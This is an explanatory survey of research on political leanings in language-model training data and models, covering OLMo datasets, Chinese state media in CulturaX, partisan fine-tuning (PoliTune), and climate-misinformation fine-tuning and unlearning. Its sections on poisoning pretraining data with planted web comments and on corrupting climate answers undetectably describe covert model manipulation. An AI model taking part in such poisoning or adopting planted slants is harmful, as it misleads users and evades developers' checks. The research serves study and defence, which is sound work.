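| Example answers | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
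| Answer pairs | OLMo 3, fine-tuning (DPO) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, but more than nine in ten documents are neutral. "Neutral" here includes recipes and product pages as well as balanced writing about politics.

The classifier misses more left-leaning text than right-leaning text. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 2,923 human-labeled American news articles. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which it often labeled as neutral. The human labels matched 83% of its left-leaning labels and 80% of its right-leaning ones. It did better on 145 web documents that took a clear side, finding 81% of those on the left and 89% of those on the right. These tests suggest that the true imbalance could be larger than the table shows.

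Neutral documents could cause errors in either direction. They make up about 94% of the Dolma 3 sample, so if the classifier wrongly assigned a side to 1 in 100 of them, those mistakes would make up about a sixth of the documents it called political. The test on web documents can't rule this out because it included no neutral ones. The classifier consists of language models, and Sakhawat and colleagues found that such models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning.

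As a check, Ceron and colleagues matched the documents' web addresses to a list of 94 widely read American news outlets. In Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, 80% to 86% of the matching documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it sounds, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, so the result would have been almost the same if every outlet had contributed the same number of articles. The check does suggest that the imbalance arises simply because training sets copy popular American news sites, most of which lean left.

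### Why the fine-tuning data is more skewed

OLMo 3's fine-tuning sets contain less political text than the pretraining sets, about 2.5% of documents compared with an average of 5.4%, but that text is much more one-sided. In the example answers, the classifier labeled 3,289 documents left-leaning and 523 right-leaning.

Safety training may explain part of this. Common keywords in the political examples include "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respect", which suggests that many of these examples show a chatbot declining to demean a group of people. A developer could add such examples without thinking about party politics, and a classifier would still tend to label them left-leaning.

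The fine-tuning data would be much easier to rebalance than the pretraining data. OLMo 3's example answers take up about 3 gigabytes, while its main pretraining set takes up about 4,000. Staff could realistically review every political example in the smaller set.

### Do the models take the same positions as their data?

Ceron and colleagues compared the political leanings of training sets and models on eight policy issues, because a left-leaning training set does not necessarily produce a left-leaning model. The issues were environmental protection, the welfare state, liberal social values, open foreign policy, free-market economics, law and order, restrained public spending and restricted migration.

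To measure a position in the data, they had GPT-5.4 mini decide whether each political document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The score for an issue is:

(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A score of 1 means every document with a view supports the policy, and −1 means they all oppose it. On 200 documents that two people had labeled, the classifier's average precision was 78%, meaning that about a fifth of its labels were wrong, and its average recall was 84%. The two labelers also sometimes disagreed, especially about public spending.

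To measure a model's position, the researchers gave it 239 statements from online guides that help European voters choose a party. One statement proposed free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Models often change their answer when the wording changes, so the researchers used six versions of every statement, including a negated one, with 12 sets of instructions. They collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. Averaging the answers gives a score from −1 to 1 for each issue, and a model that agrees and disagrees equally often scores zero.

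Across issues, the scores for the data and the models rose and fell together closely, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect). The correlation was 0.92 between OLMo 3's base model and its main pretraining set, and 0.96 between the model after the first fine-tuning step and the example answers from that step. It was weakest for Pythia, at 0.66, and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

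Ceron and colleagues conclude that OLMo 3 acquired its pattern of positions in pretraining, since fine-tuning raised the correlation only slightly. This fits Rozado's finding that base models lean mildly left. But a correlation only shows whether the pattern across issues is the same, and it would not change if fine-tuning doubled the strength of every position. The example answers took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, so fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing lean.

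### Environmental protection

The human labelers agreed with each other most about environmental protection, and the data on that issue was lopsided. Ceron and colleagues published detailed counts for RefinedWeb, the Pile and the data behind OLMo 2, the previous version of OLMo. In the sample from OLMo 2's main pretraining set, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.60. Supporting documents made up 80% of those that took a side, compared with 79% in RefinedWeb and 77% in the Pile. Among OLMo 2's example answers for fine-tuning, 304 were in favor and 9 against, so 97% of those that took a side were in favor.

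The models in the study also favored environmental protection. A developer who wanted equal numbers of documents for and against it would have to delete most of the documents in favor or find many more against.

These figures concern policy, though, because Ceron and colleagues defined the issue as climate action, green energy and the regulation of emissions. The four-to-one ratio does not measure how accurate the training text is about the temperature record or the causes of warming. The imbalance could still affect how a model answers an open question about a carbon tax.

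### Why different curation gives similar politics

The developers of these training sets used different sources and filters, yet the pretraining sets had very similar politics. All four leaned the same way on every issue. Ceron and colleagues found that the average correlation between pairs of sets across the eight issues was 0.96, and the lowest, between the Pile and Dolmino 3, was 0.93.

The filters mostly select for length, punctuation, clean language and resemblance to other good writing. An article in favor of a carbon tax can easily match an article against one on all of these, so the filters can discard most of the web and still leave the balance between the two sides roughly as it was.

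Curation was associated with some differences in strength. RefinedWeb and the Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four, differed significantly from both OLMo 3 sets on open foreign policy and on free-market economics, where one pair's score was about twice as strong as the other's. The pairs did not differ significantly on law and order or public spending.

The overall balance can also change between versions of a model. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was about 2.8 in OLMo 2's main pretraining set, compared with 1.77 for OLMo 3. If Ceron and colleagues classified both sets in the same way, the developer reduced the ratio by more than a third, intentionally or not.

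The similarity between training sets also weakens the evidence that each model learned its positions from its own data. If all the sets have nearly the same politics, a model will match other models' data almost as well as its own. Each correlation is also very uncertain because it rests on only eight issues. For Falcon 2, the correlation was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not show that changing the data would change the model.

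They ask developers to document what their data contains, but they don't argue for including equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. They call a model's consistent views "stances" because "bias" suggests something that needs correcting.

### The Supreme Court comparison

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) compared models with both their training data and the public on narrower questions. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, an existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the Court's position.

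The researchers asked eight models the same questions, 30 times each. They then searched five open training sets for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B scored each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favor). Its scores agreed reasonably well with human readers' scores (rank correlation of 0.68).

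Two early versions of OLMo matched their pretraining set, Dolma, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.63, significantly better than they matched the survey answers of the public, Democrats or Republicans. These correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues found, and even 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation between cases unexplained. But 32 specific questions are a harder test than eight broad issues, so a moderate match is still informative.

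The results for the other models show why the findings are hard to interpret. GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other open sets, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. It may have learned from similar web pages, or models and web text may agree on these cases for some other reason. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an open set that resembles its training data, and 0.48 with the views of Democrats, a difference small enough to be chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not significantly match the open sets used as substitutes for its training data.

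Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its fine-tuning data, which seems to conflict with the 0.96 that Ceron and colleagues report for OLMo 3. Xu and colleagues may have had too little to compare, since only 15 of the 32 court cases came up in one fine-tuning set and only 10 in the other. A model can learn a general attitude from fine-tuning examples that never mention a particular case.

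### Changing the data on purpose

To show that text causes a model's positions, researchers have to change the text and see whether the positions change, an approach they have also used with Chinese state media. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and Reddit. They tested each model before and after with the political compass, a questionnaire that gives separate economic and social scores from −10 to 10.

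The models generally moved in the direction of the new text. The most striking change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side, after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. That is 6 points on a 20-point scale. Most of the other changes were small, which Feng and colleagues took as a sign that the effects of a model's original pretraining are hard to undo.

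The experiment is good evidence that partisan text can shift a model's politics, because the researchers chose the text and compared the same model before and after training on it. It is weaker evidence about today's chatbots. RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2019 and are much smaller than current models, and the political compass is the kind of fixed-option quiz that Rozado criticizes. The experiment also added concentrated partisan text at the end of training, whereas only a few percent of the documents in an ordinary web corpus are political, and they are mixed in with everything else.

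Fine-tuning is a cheaper way to change a model's politics. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) made left-leaning and right-leaning versions of two larger open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They started with posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, for the right-leaning versions and posts from Democratic forums on Reddit for the left-leaning ones.

Raw posts made poor training material because they were often badly argued and inconsistent in style. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to discard weak or off-message posts and write a question that each remaining post could answer. The larger model then wrote two new answers to each question, one that fitted the target ideology and one that contradicted it. The researchers used DPO to make the first kind of answer more likely than the second.

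They kept costs down by using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. The technique adds a correction to a grid, made by multiplying two much thinner grids, and training adjusts only the thin ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, for example, two thin grids 8 numbers wide contain 65,536 adjustable numbers in total, compared with almost 17 million in the original.

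Agiza and colleagues report that they could steer the models towards either ideology this way. Rozado cites research in which fairly cheap fine-tuning made a model left-leaning, moderate or right-leaning. Ceron and colleagues, reviewing earlier attempts, conclude more cautiously that it is possible to change a model's leaning slightly. The attempts differ in their models, data and tests, so they do not give a single figure for how far fine-tuning can move a chatbot.

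One training example from *PoliTune* shows how political fine-tuning can also affect factual answers. The question is how the model makes sure its sources on geopolitical history are credible. In the preferred answer for the right-leaning version, it looks for institutions that "share my values", such as the Heritage Foundation, and relies on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the rejected answer, it cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. Training on this pair makes the model less likely to recommend checking a claim against several sources, whatever the claim is about.

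## Chinese state media in training data

Researchers have shifted models' politics by training them on partisan text. A government can have a similar effect without access to any model, because developers copy most of their training text from the web, and governments influence what is published there. China's government scripts newspaper articles and censors its critics. A developer who copies the Chinese-language web without applying a political filter therefore still gets text that the government has shaped for political reasons.

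In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace such text into training data and look for its effects on chatbots' answers. They use "state-coordinated media" for material that the Chinese state has written or selected, and mostly avoid "propaganda" because people also use that word to attack media they oppose.

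### State wording in an open training set

For the first study, the researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set of cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl.

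Waight and colleagues compared documents by their five-word sequences. Two documents score 0 if they share no sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. The rate was much higher for political documents, reaching 24% among those that named certain leaders or institutions. It was close to the overall rate for documents about soccer or the weather.

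Most of the 3.1 million matching documents share only some passages with state-coordinated media, so the figure is not a count of propaganda articles. Even a page that quoted an official text at length in order to criticize it could match. But the count also leaves out some of the Chinese state's influence, because the two collections cover only part of what the state writes.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would miss most of the matching documents. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction.

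Waight and colleagues found that matching documents were about 12 times as common as documents that shared wording with Chinese-language Wikipedia. They also report a ratio of 41, but that comparison is less fair because it counts Wikipedia documents by web address instead of by shared wording.

### Memorized phrases in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so for the second study the researchers looked for phrases that the companies' models had memorized. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and a similar number typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorized if less than 40% of the characters had to change to turn the continuation into the real ending.

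The five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. One memorized phrase includes "enhance the Four Consciousnesses, strengthen the Four Confidences". A model is very unlikely to produce this slogan by chance, so the slogan was almost certainly in its training data.

The percentages do not show how much state media the models memorized overall, because the researchers chose the phrases most likely to turn up. A slogan may also have reached a model through any of thousands of pages. Most importantly, a model can memorize a slogan without becoming more favorable to the government that wrote it.

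### Adding state news to a model

The third study tested that last step. It is the only one of the six in which researchers changed a model's training data, so it alone shows directly that state media can alter answers.

Researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, on three kinds of text: news that the government had scripted; other news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length; and ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned each copy on the same English examples. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning.

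After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model did almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. This figure doesn't measure how much more favorable the answers were, but some of the changes were large. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said no and called China a democratic country.

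The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, so part of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events, which suggests that the scripts themselves matter, not just the subjects they cover.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a real chatbot. Waight and colleagues trained the model on the state news at the end of pretraining, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. They present the result as showing a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

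The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and Korean, whose writing systems overlap with Chinese, though it was weaker in Korean. English answers changed too, but less. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from which prompt. The assistants found the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese-language answer 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

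The researchers then had language models judge a larger set of answers. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favorable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom.

The study changed only the language of the question, so it shows that language caused the difference, but it cannot show why. Chinese writers with no connection to the state may also be more positive about China than English-language writers are, and developers may fine-tune their models differently in the two languages. The English answer is not a neutral baseline either, because English-language training text has political leanings of its own. Determining whether the Chinese answer is biased relative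 to the evidence would require checking its claims.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese-language answers were again more favorable.

The researchers also examined a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics. In 46 of them, users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, while in 29 they were looking for an answer. A slant in the model can therefore also reach people who never asked ChatGPT anything but read text it wrote for others.

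### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 other countries. At least 70% of the world's speakers of each country's national language live in that country, so its media probably supply much of the political text in that language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

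The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favorably in its language than in English. For countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern mostly persisted when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so the models were not more positive about everything in those languages.

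This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, some of their languages have little text online, which could affect a model's answers regardless of who wrote that text. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media explains the six results together better than the alternatives do.

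### The same tests on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the companies had essentially retired the models it covered by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated their analyses on newer models, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

*Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports that all nine models it covers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Six language models from several companies judged the answers, so this result depends less on any one judge than the original result did. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists.

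In the paper, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. In the new versions, the researchers left out every question that a model refused in either language. This removed 23.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions and 22.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so their figures cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

*Memorization Evidence* also found that newer models completed more of the memorized phrases. Larger models generally memorize more, but part of the increase may come from changes in the method. The researchers now accept a match anywhere in the answer. They also allowed the newer models longer answers and told them to continue the text without commentary.

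Comparing a chatbot's answers across languages can understate its slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favorable to China than its English ones only 59% of the time, but the English answers were already strongly pro-China. One described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* instead compares the models within each language, and finds V4 Pro the most favorable to China in both. DeepSeek also has to follow Chinese rules about what chatbots may say, so its training text is probably not the only reason for the slant.

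An American developer could close the gap between languages by having its chatbot translate every question into English first. Waight and colleagues note that this would remove a visible symptom of state media's influence but not the influence itself.

### Volume is not weight of evidence

Wording that appears more often in pretraining text has more influence on a model, and pretraining doesn't check whether repeated claims come from independent sources. If a government sends out one script and 500 newspapers print it, the training set may gain 500 documents that should count as only one source of evidence. Deduplication removes some of the copies, but CulturaX had already been deduplicated and still contained the 3.1 million matches.

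The amount of critical and independent text can be just as misleading, because censorship removes criticism before any developer collects the text. State outlets can also afford to publish for free, while many independent ones charge readers or block AI companies. According to FDD (2026), a report from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the same problem arises when chatbots search the web, and they often send users to state media because prominent Western outlets are behind paywalls.

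Repetition does not make a claim false, either. Waight and colleagues also tested questions about national vaccination schedules, and found signs that public health institutions influence models in much the same way as state media do. We know how much the Earth has warmed from the temperature record, not from how many web pages give a particular figure. Likewise, text in open training sets largely favors environmental protection, but that is not evidence that the policies are good.

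### Text that outsiders plant

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could influence chatbots by adding text, such as public comments, to websites they do not own. The researchers simulated this without posting on real sites. They estimated that a small share of the added text would survive the crawling and filtering used to build an open training set, partly because the filters assess each page as a whole and do not separate visitors' comments from the main text.

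They then trained small models on data containing a small amount of text that favored one company over a rival. The pretrained models clearly shifted towards the favored company. After fine-tuning, most of the effect disappeared in the larger models, though even the largest of these was far smaller than commercial models.

In the Llama 2 experiment, by contrast, a strong effect remained after fine-tuning, most likely because Waight and colleagues added a concentrated block of state news at the end, while Graf and colleagues mixed small amounts of planted text throughout pretraining. Graf and colleagues' method is closer to how planted text would reach a real model. But neither experiment measured the effect on a commercial chatbot, and Graf and colleagues tested preferences between companies, not political views.

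Developers could reduce the risk by removing comments or filtering them separately, but that would not help much with official Chinese phrasing, which also appears in the main text of ordinary pages.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

A chatbot that searches the web can draw on partisan text it was not trained on. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on US election questions and published the results in Politico Magazine on September 25, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that presented itself as a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

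NewsGuard sells reliability labels for sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It also chose the questions, and the percentage may not reflect how often ordinary voters see these sites. A citation alone does not show that the answer repeated the site's slant.

In a clearer example of influence on an answer, NPR asked ChatGPT the following month which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that the chatbot listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, praised the detail of his plan and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories on that site were about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network behind the site in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, and NPR could not find out who ran the network.

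Google's products avoided promoting the sites, according to the original NPR report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). The problem therefore depends partly on how a company selects its sources. A company can also drop a site from its search results, without retraining the model, as soon as it discovers who the site promotes.

Chatbots sometimes handle such material better than search engines do. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested both on foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots failed less often, although both cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or did not challenge a false premise, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered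 only false information.

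## Two experiments: training on false climate claims and training only on true statements

State news changed how Llama 2 described China's government, but many of those descriptions were matters of opinion. Two experiments from 2024 dealt with factual claims. In one, researchers trained a model on false climate claims and counted how many of its answers became wrong. In the other, researchers trained models only to prefer true statements to false ones, then checked them for political slant.

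### Labeling climate claims as true or false

Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, studied how misinformation on one subject changes a model and how well a developer can repair the damage. They used two existing collections of claims to build one set of climate questions with true answers and another with false answers.

One collection, Climate Fever, labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The researchers treated supported claims as true and refuted claims as false, and dropped the rest.

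The other collection, GW Stance, records opinions. Workers had judged whether each statement agreed with the idea that climate change is a serious concern, disagreed with it or was neutral, but not whether the statement was true. Fore and colleagues nevertheless labeled a statement true if every worker had marked it "agree" or "neutral", and false if every worker had marked it "disagree" or "neutral". Where some workers chose "agree" and others "disagree", the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to choose the label and dropped any statement it classified as neutral or unclear.

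This shortcut can mislabel claims in both directions. The false claim that global warming will wipe out humanity within ten years implies that climate change is a serious concern, so it would probably go into the true set. A correct statement that warming had little to do with a particular storm might go into the false set. The labels also mix facts with policy. After training on the false set, the model called renewable energy "a job killer", which is a contestable economic prediction rather than an error about the climate.

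Some of the true answers have also gone out of date. According to one, the Arctic is losing three times as much sea ice as the Antarctic is gaining, but Antarctic sea ice has since shrunk to record lows.

GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a question to go with each claim. These questions often made the false claims look reasonable. For example, one claim was that the climate crisis was manufactured to redistribute money, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a question asking what "the conspiracy theory" about the crisis was, so the false claim would have been a correct answer. The researchers replaced such questions by hand where necessary. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

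### What the false claims did to Llama 2

Fore and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on the false set. To score its answers, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare each one with the answer in the test set and label the two "same", "different" or "contradictory". "Different" meant the two answers contained different information but could both be true.

The table shows the results before and after this training, and after four attempts to repair the model. The last column gives results for a separate set of test questions, whose listed answers are false.

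| Llama 2 | Matched the true answer | Contradicted the true answer | Matched the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.7% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| After training on false claims | 31.4% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Repair: retrieving true claims | 59.4% | 22.7% | 26.4% |
| Repair: fine-tuning on true claims | 59.2% | 17.6% | 22.3% |
| Repair: unlearning by gradient difference | 41.1% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
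| Repair: unlearning by gradient ascent | 24.2% | 44.9% | 26.4% |

Before the model was trained on the false claims, about 6% of its answers contradicted the true claim. Afterwards, more than 40% did. Almost a third of its answers still matched the true claims, so the false ones had not completely replaced what the model had learned earlier.

Answers on other subjects changed much less. On general questions, such as where to find the Eiffel Tower, the share of matching answers fell by 6.8 percentage points and the share of contradictions rose by 6. The corresponding changes on true climate claims were 28 and 35 points. Fore and colleagues call the change on general questions "essentially no degradation", which slightly understates it.

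The contrast was sharper in Llama 3 8B, which the researchers trained with low-rank adaptation, a method that uses less computation and leaves the original weights unchanged. Contradictions of true climate claims rose from 11.7% to 29.8%, while contradictions on general questions did not increase. A developer who tested only the model's general knowledge could therefore release it without noticing that someone had corrupted its climate answers.

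The one visible sign of tampering was that Llama 2's answers to the true-claim questions shrank from an average of 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 20, because the false examples were short. The researchers think that someone could avoid this by writing false examples in the model's usual style.

### The sea-level answer

The model gave two kinds of bad answers. Some were hostile and did not really address the question. For example, when asked whether human activities cause climate change, the model replied that global warming is a hoax. Fore and colleagues expect most users to notice such answers. They worry more about the second kind, which sound helpful but contain a specific error.

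The main example is a question about how melting polar ice has affected sea levels. The model answered that sea levels had risen "only 4.2 millimeters" since 1993 and that the polar ice caps had started to melt that year. The answer in the test set was that sea levels had risen about eight inches since 1880.

The fair comparison for the model's figure is the rise since 1993, which Fore and colleagues take from NASA. That rise is almost four inches, or about 100 millimeters, so the model's figure was about 24 times too small. Eight inches, or about 203 millimeters, is 48 times the model's figure but covers a different period. A grader who looked only at the numbers and ignored the periods would mark "about four inches since 1993" as wrong, although it is correct.

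The false answer is plausible because parts of it are nearly right. A rise of 100 millimeters in about 30 years averages a little over 3 millimeters a year, so 4.2 millimeters is believable for a single recent year. The model may have presented a yearly rate as a total. The year 1993 is also significant because the continuous satellite record of sea level began then, although the melting did not.

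The test set's answer is also slightly wrong. It attributes all eight inches of the rise to melting ice, but much of the rise came from seawater expanding as it warmed.

### Repairing the model

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. For each test question, a program searched the training set of true claims for similar questions and gave the model their answers. This brought the share of matching answers back to 59.4%, almost exactly where it started, but 22.7% of answers still contradicted the true claim. The researchers suspect that the fairly small collection of true claims limited the result.

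Fine-tuning on the true set restored about as many matching answers and left somewhat fewer contradictions, but the repaired model still contradicted true claims almost three times as often as the original did.

Unlearning starts from the false claims. In its simplest form, gradient ascent, a computer runs ordinary training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the false answers less likely. Nothing in this process makes correct answers more likely, and the model came out slightly worse than before the repair. Gradient difference combines the reversed training with ordinary training on material the model should keep. The computer adjusts the weights to reduce:

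error on material to keep − error on false claims

This left the fewest contradictions of the four repairs, at 11.2%, but only 41.1% of answers matched the true ones. Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning is highly effective against this kind of misinformation. Their figures support this for gradient difference but not for gradient ascent.

A low rate of contradiction doesn't mean that a model is accurate. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 contradicted the true claim in 1.8% of its answers but matched it in only 15.6%. Most of its answers neither agreed nor disagreed with the claim, so a user would have learned little about the climate from them.

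The repairs also need different amounts of work. Unlearning gave its best results after about two passes through the data, while fine-tuning on true claims took five. Users can flag the bad answers that unlearning needs, but someone must supply good answers for fine-tuning. With retrieval, a developer can correct or update the reference documents without retraining the model.

None of the four repairs fully restored the original model, so keeping false claims out of the training data is better than trying to remove their effects later. However, small models from 2023 and 2024 are a weak guide to how large current ones would respond. The more recent experiment with Chinese state news also used Llama 2, though a version almost twice the size.

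Fore and colleagues used fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining on false information, which would have cost far more. The false claims were therefore concentrated at the end of the model's training, which probably exaggerates their effect, as in the state-news experiment. The climate experiment is better evidence of what a developer or a malicious employee could do deliberately than of what scattered misinformation on the web does.

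### Reward models trained only on truth

If false claims make a model less accurate, a developer might hope that training only on uncontroversial truths would make it both accurate and politically neutral. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on reward models, which score the answers that a chatbot learns to give.

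The researchers began with three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. To test the models, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for a law requiring paid family leave, and the right-leaning one leaves the decision to employers. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to keep the two statements similar in style and length, and they read samples to check them.

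All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This could be one source of the left slant in chatbots, but the scores don't show which part of the training caused it. People who compare answers may at once reward accuracy, politeness, harmlessness and agreement with their own politics.

Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models on truth alone, using four sets of true and false statements:

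- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" to a mirror three times.
- FEVER has statements about people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia.
- SciQ has questions about school science.
- The researchers' own set has 4,000 simple statements written by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, such as that orangutans are great apes or, falsely, that Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun.

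The researchers paired each true statement with a false one and trained each model to score the true one higher. None of the new models had previously been trained on human preferences.

The researchers searched all four sets for political keywords, read the matches and removed the political ones, because even correct political items would have made it harder to tell whether ordinary facts alone could produce a slant. These items made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other set. SciQ contained 35 items about climate change, including a question about what was primarily to blame for recent global warming, with the correct answer "human actions". The researchers also had GPT-3.5 check 1,000 examples from each set, and this too turned up very little political content.

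The new reward models started from three sizes of Pythia, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. The researchers paired each size with each of four training sets and trained each of the 12 combinations five times on different parts of the data. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning political statements scored higher on average than the right-leaning ones. The lean was usually stronger in the larger models.

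This result surprised the researchers. They had trained the models to tell true statements about apes and planets from false ones, and the models then preferred one side's statements about family leave and labor unions.

### Which topics leaned left

Fulay and colleagues also estimated how the lean varied by topic, using a general lean across the political statements and an adjustment for each topic. The sum of the two is how much higher the left-leaning statements scored on that topic, on average, than the right-leaning ones. A negative sum means the right-leaning statements scored higher.

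| Topic | Lead in truth-trained models | Lead in ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Renewable energy | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Immigration | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Climate change | 0.07 | 1.37 |
| Taxation | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Death penalty | −0.15 | 0.48 |

Reward models can use different scales, so the numbers are comparable within a column but not between columns.

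Fulay and colleagues name climate among the topics with an especially strong lean. This holds for the ordinary reward models, where the left's lead was larger on climate than on any of the other 14 topics studied. In the truth-trained models, the adjustment for climate was only 0.016 and not statistically significant, so the lean on climate was about the same as the general lean. Training on ordinary facts therefore did little to add a left lean specific to climate.

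The strong climate lean in the ordinary models must have another source. The people whose preferences were used to train those models may have favored scientifically accurate answers about the climate, or they may have favored environmental policies. A score for a political statement can't separate the two, especially since statements about the climate often combine a factual claim with a demand for action.

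### Where the slant could come from

One explanation is that left-leaning statements rest on true claims more often, so a model that has learned to recognize truth scores them higher. This is worth considering because Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research that found political groups differ in their trust in science and in how easily misinformation persuades them.

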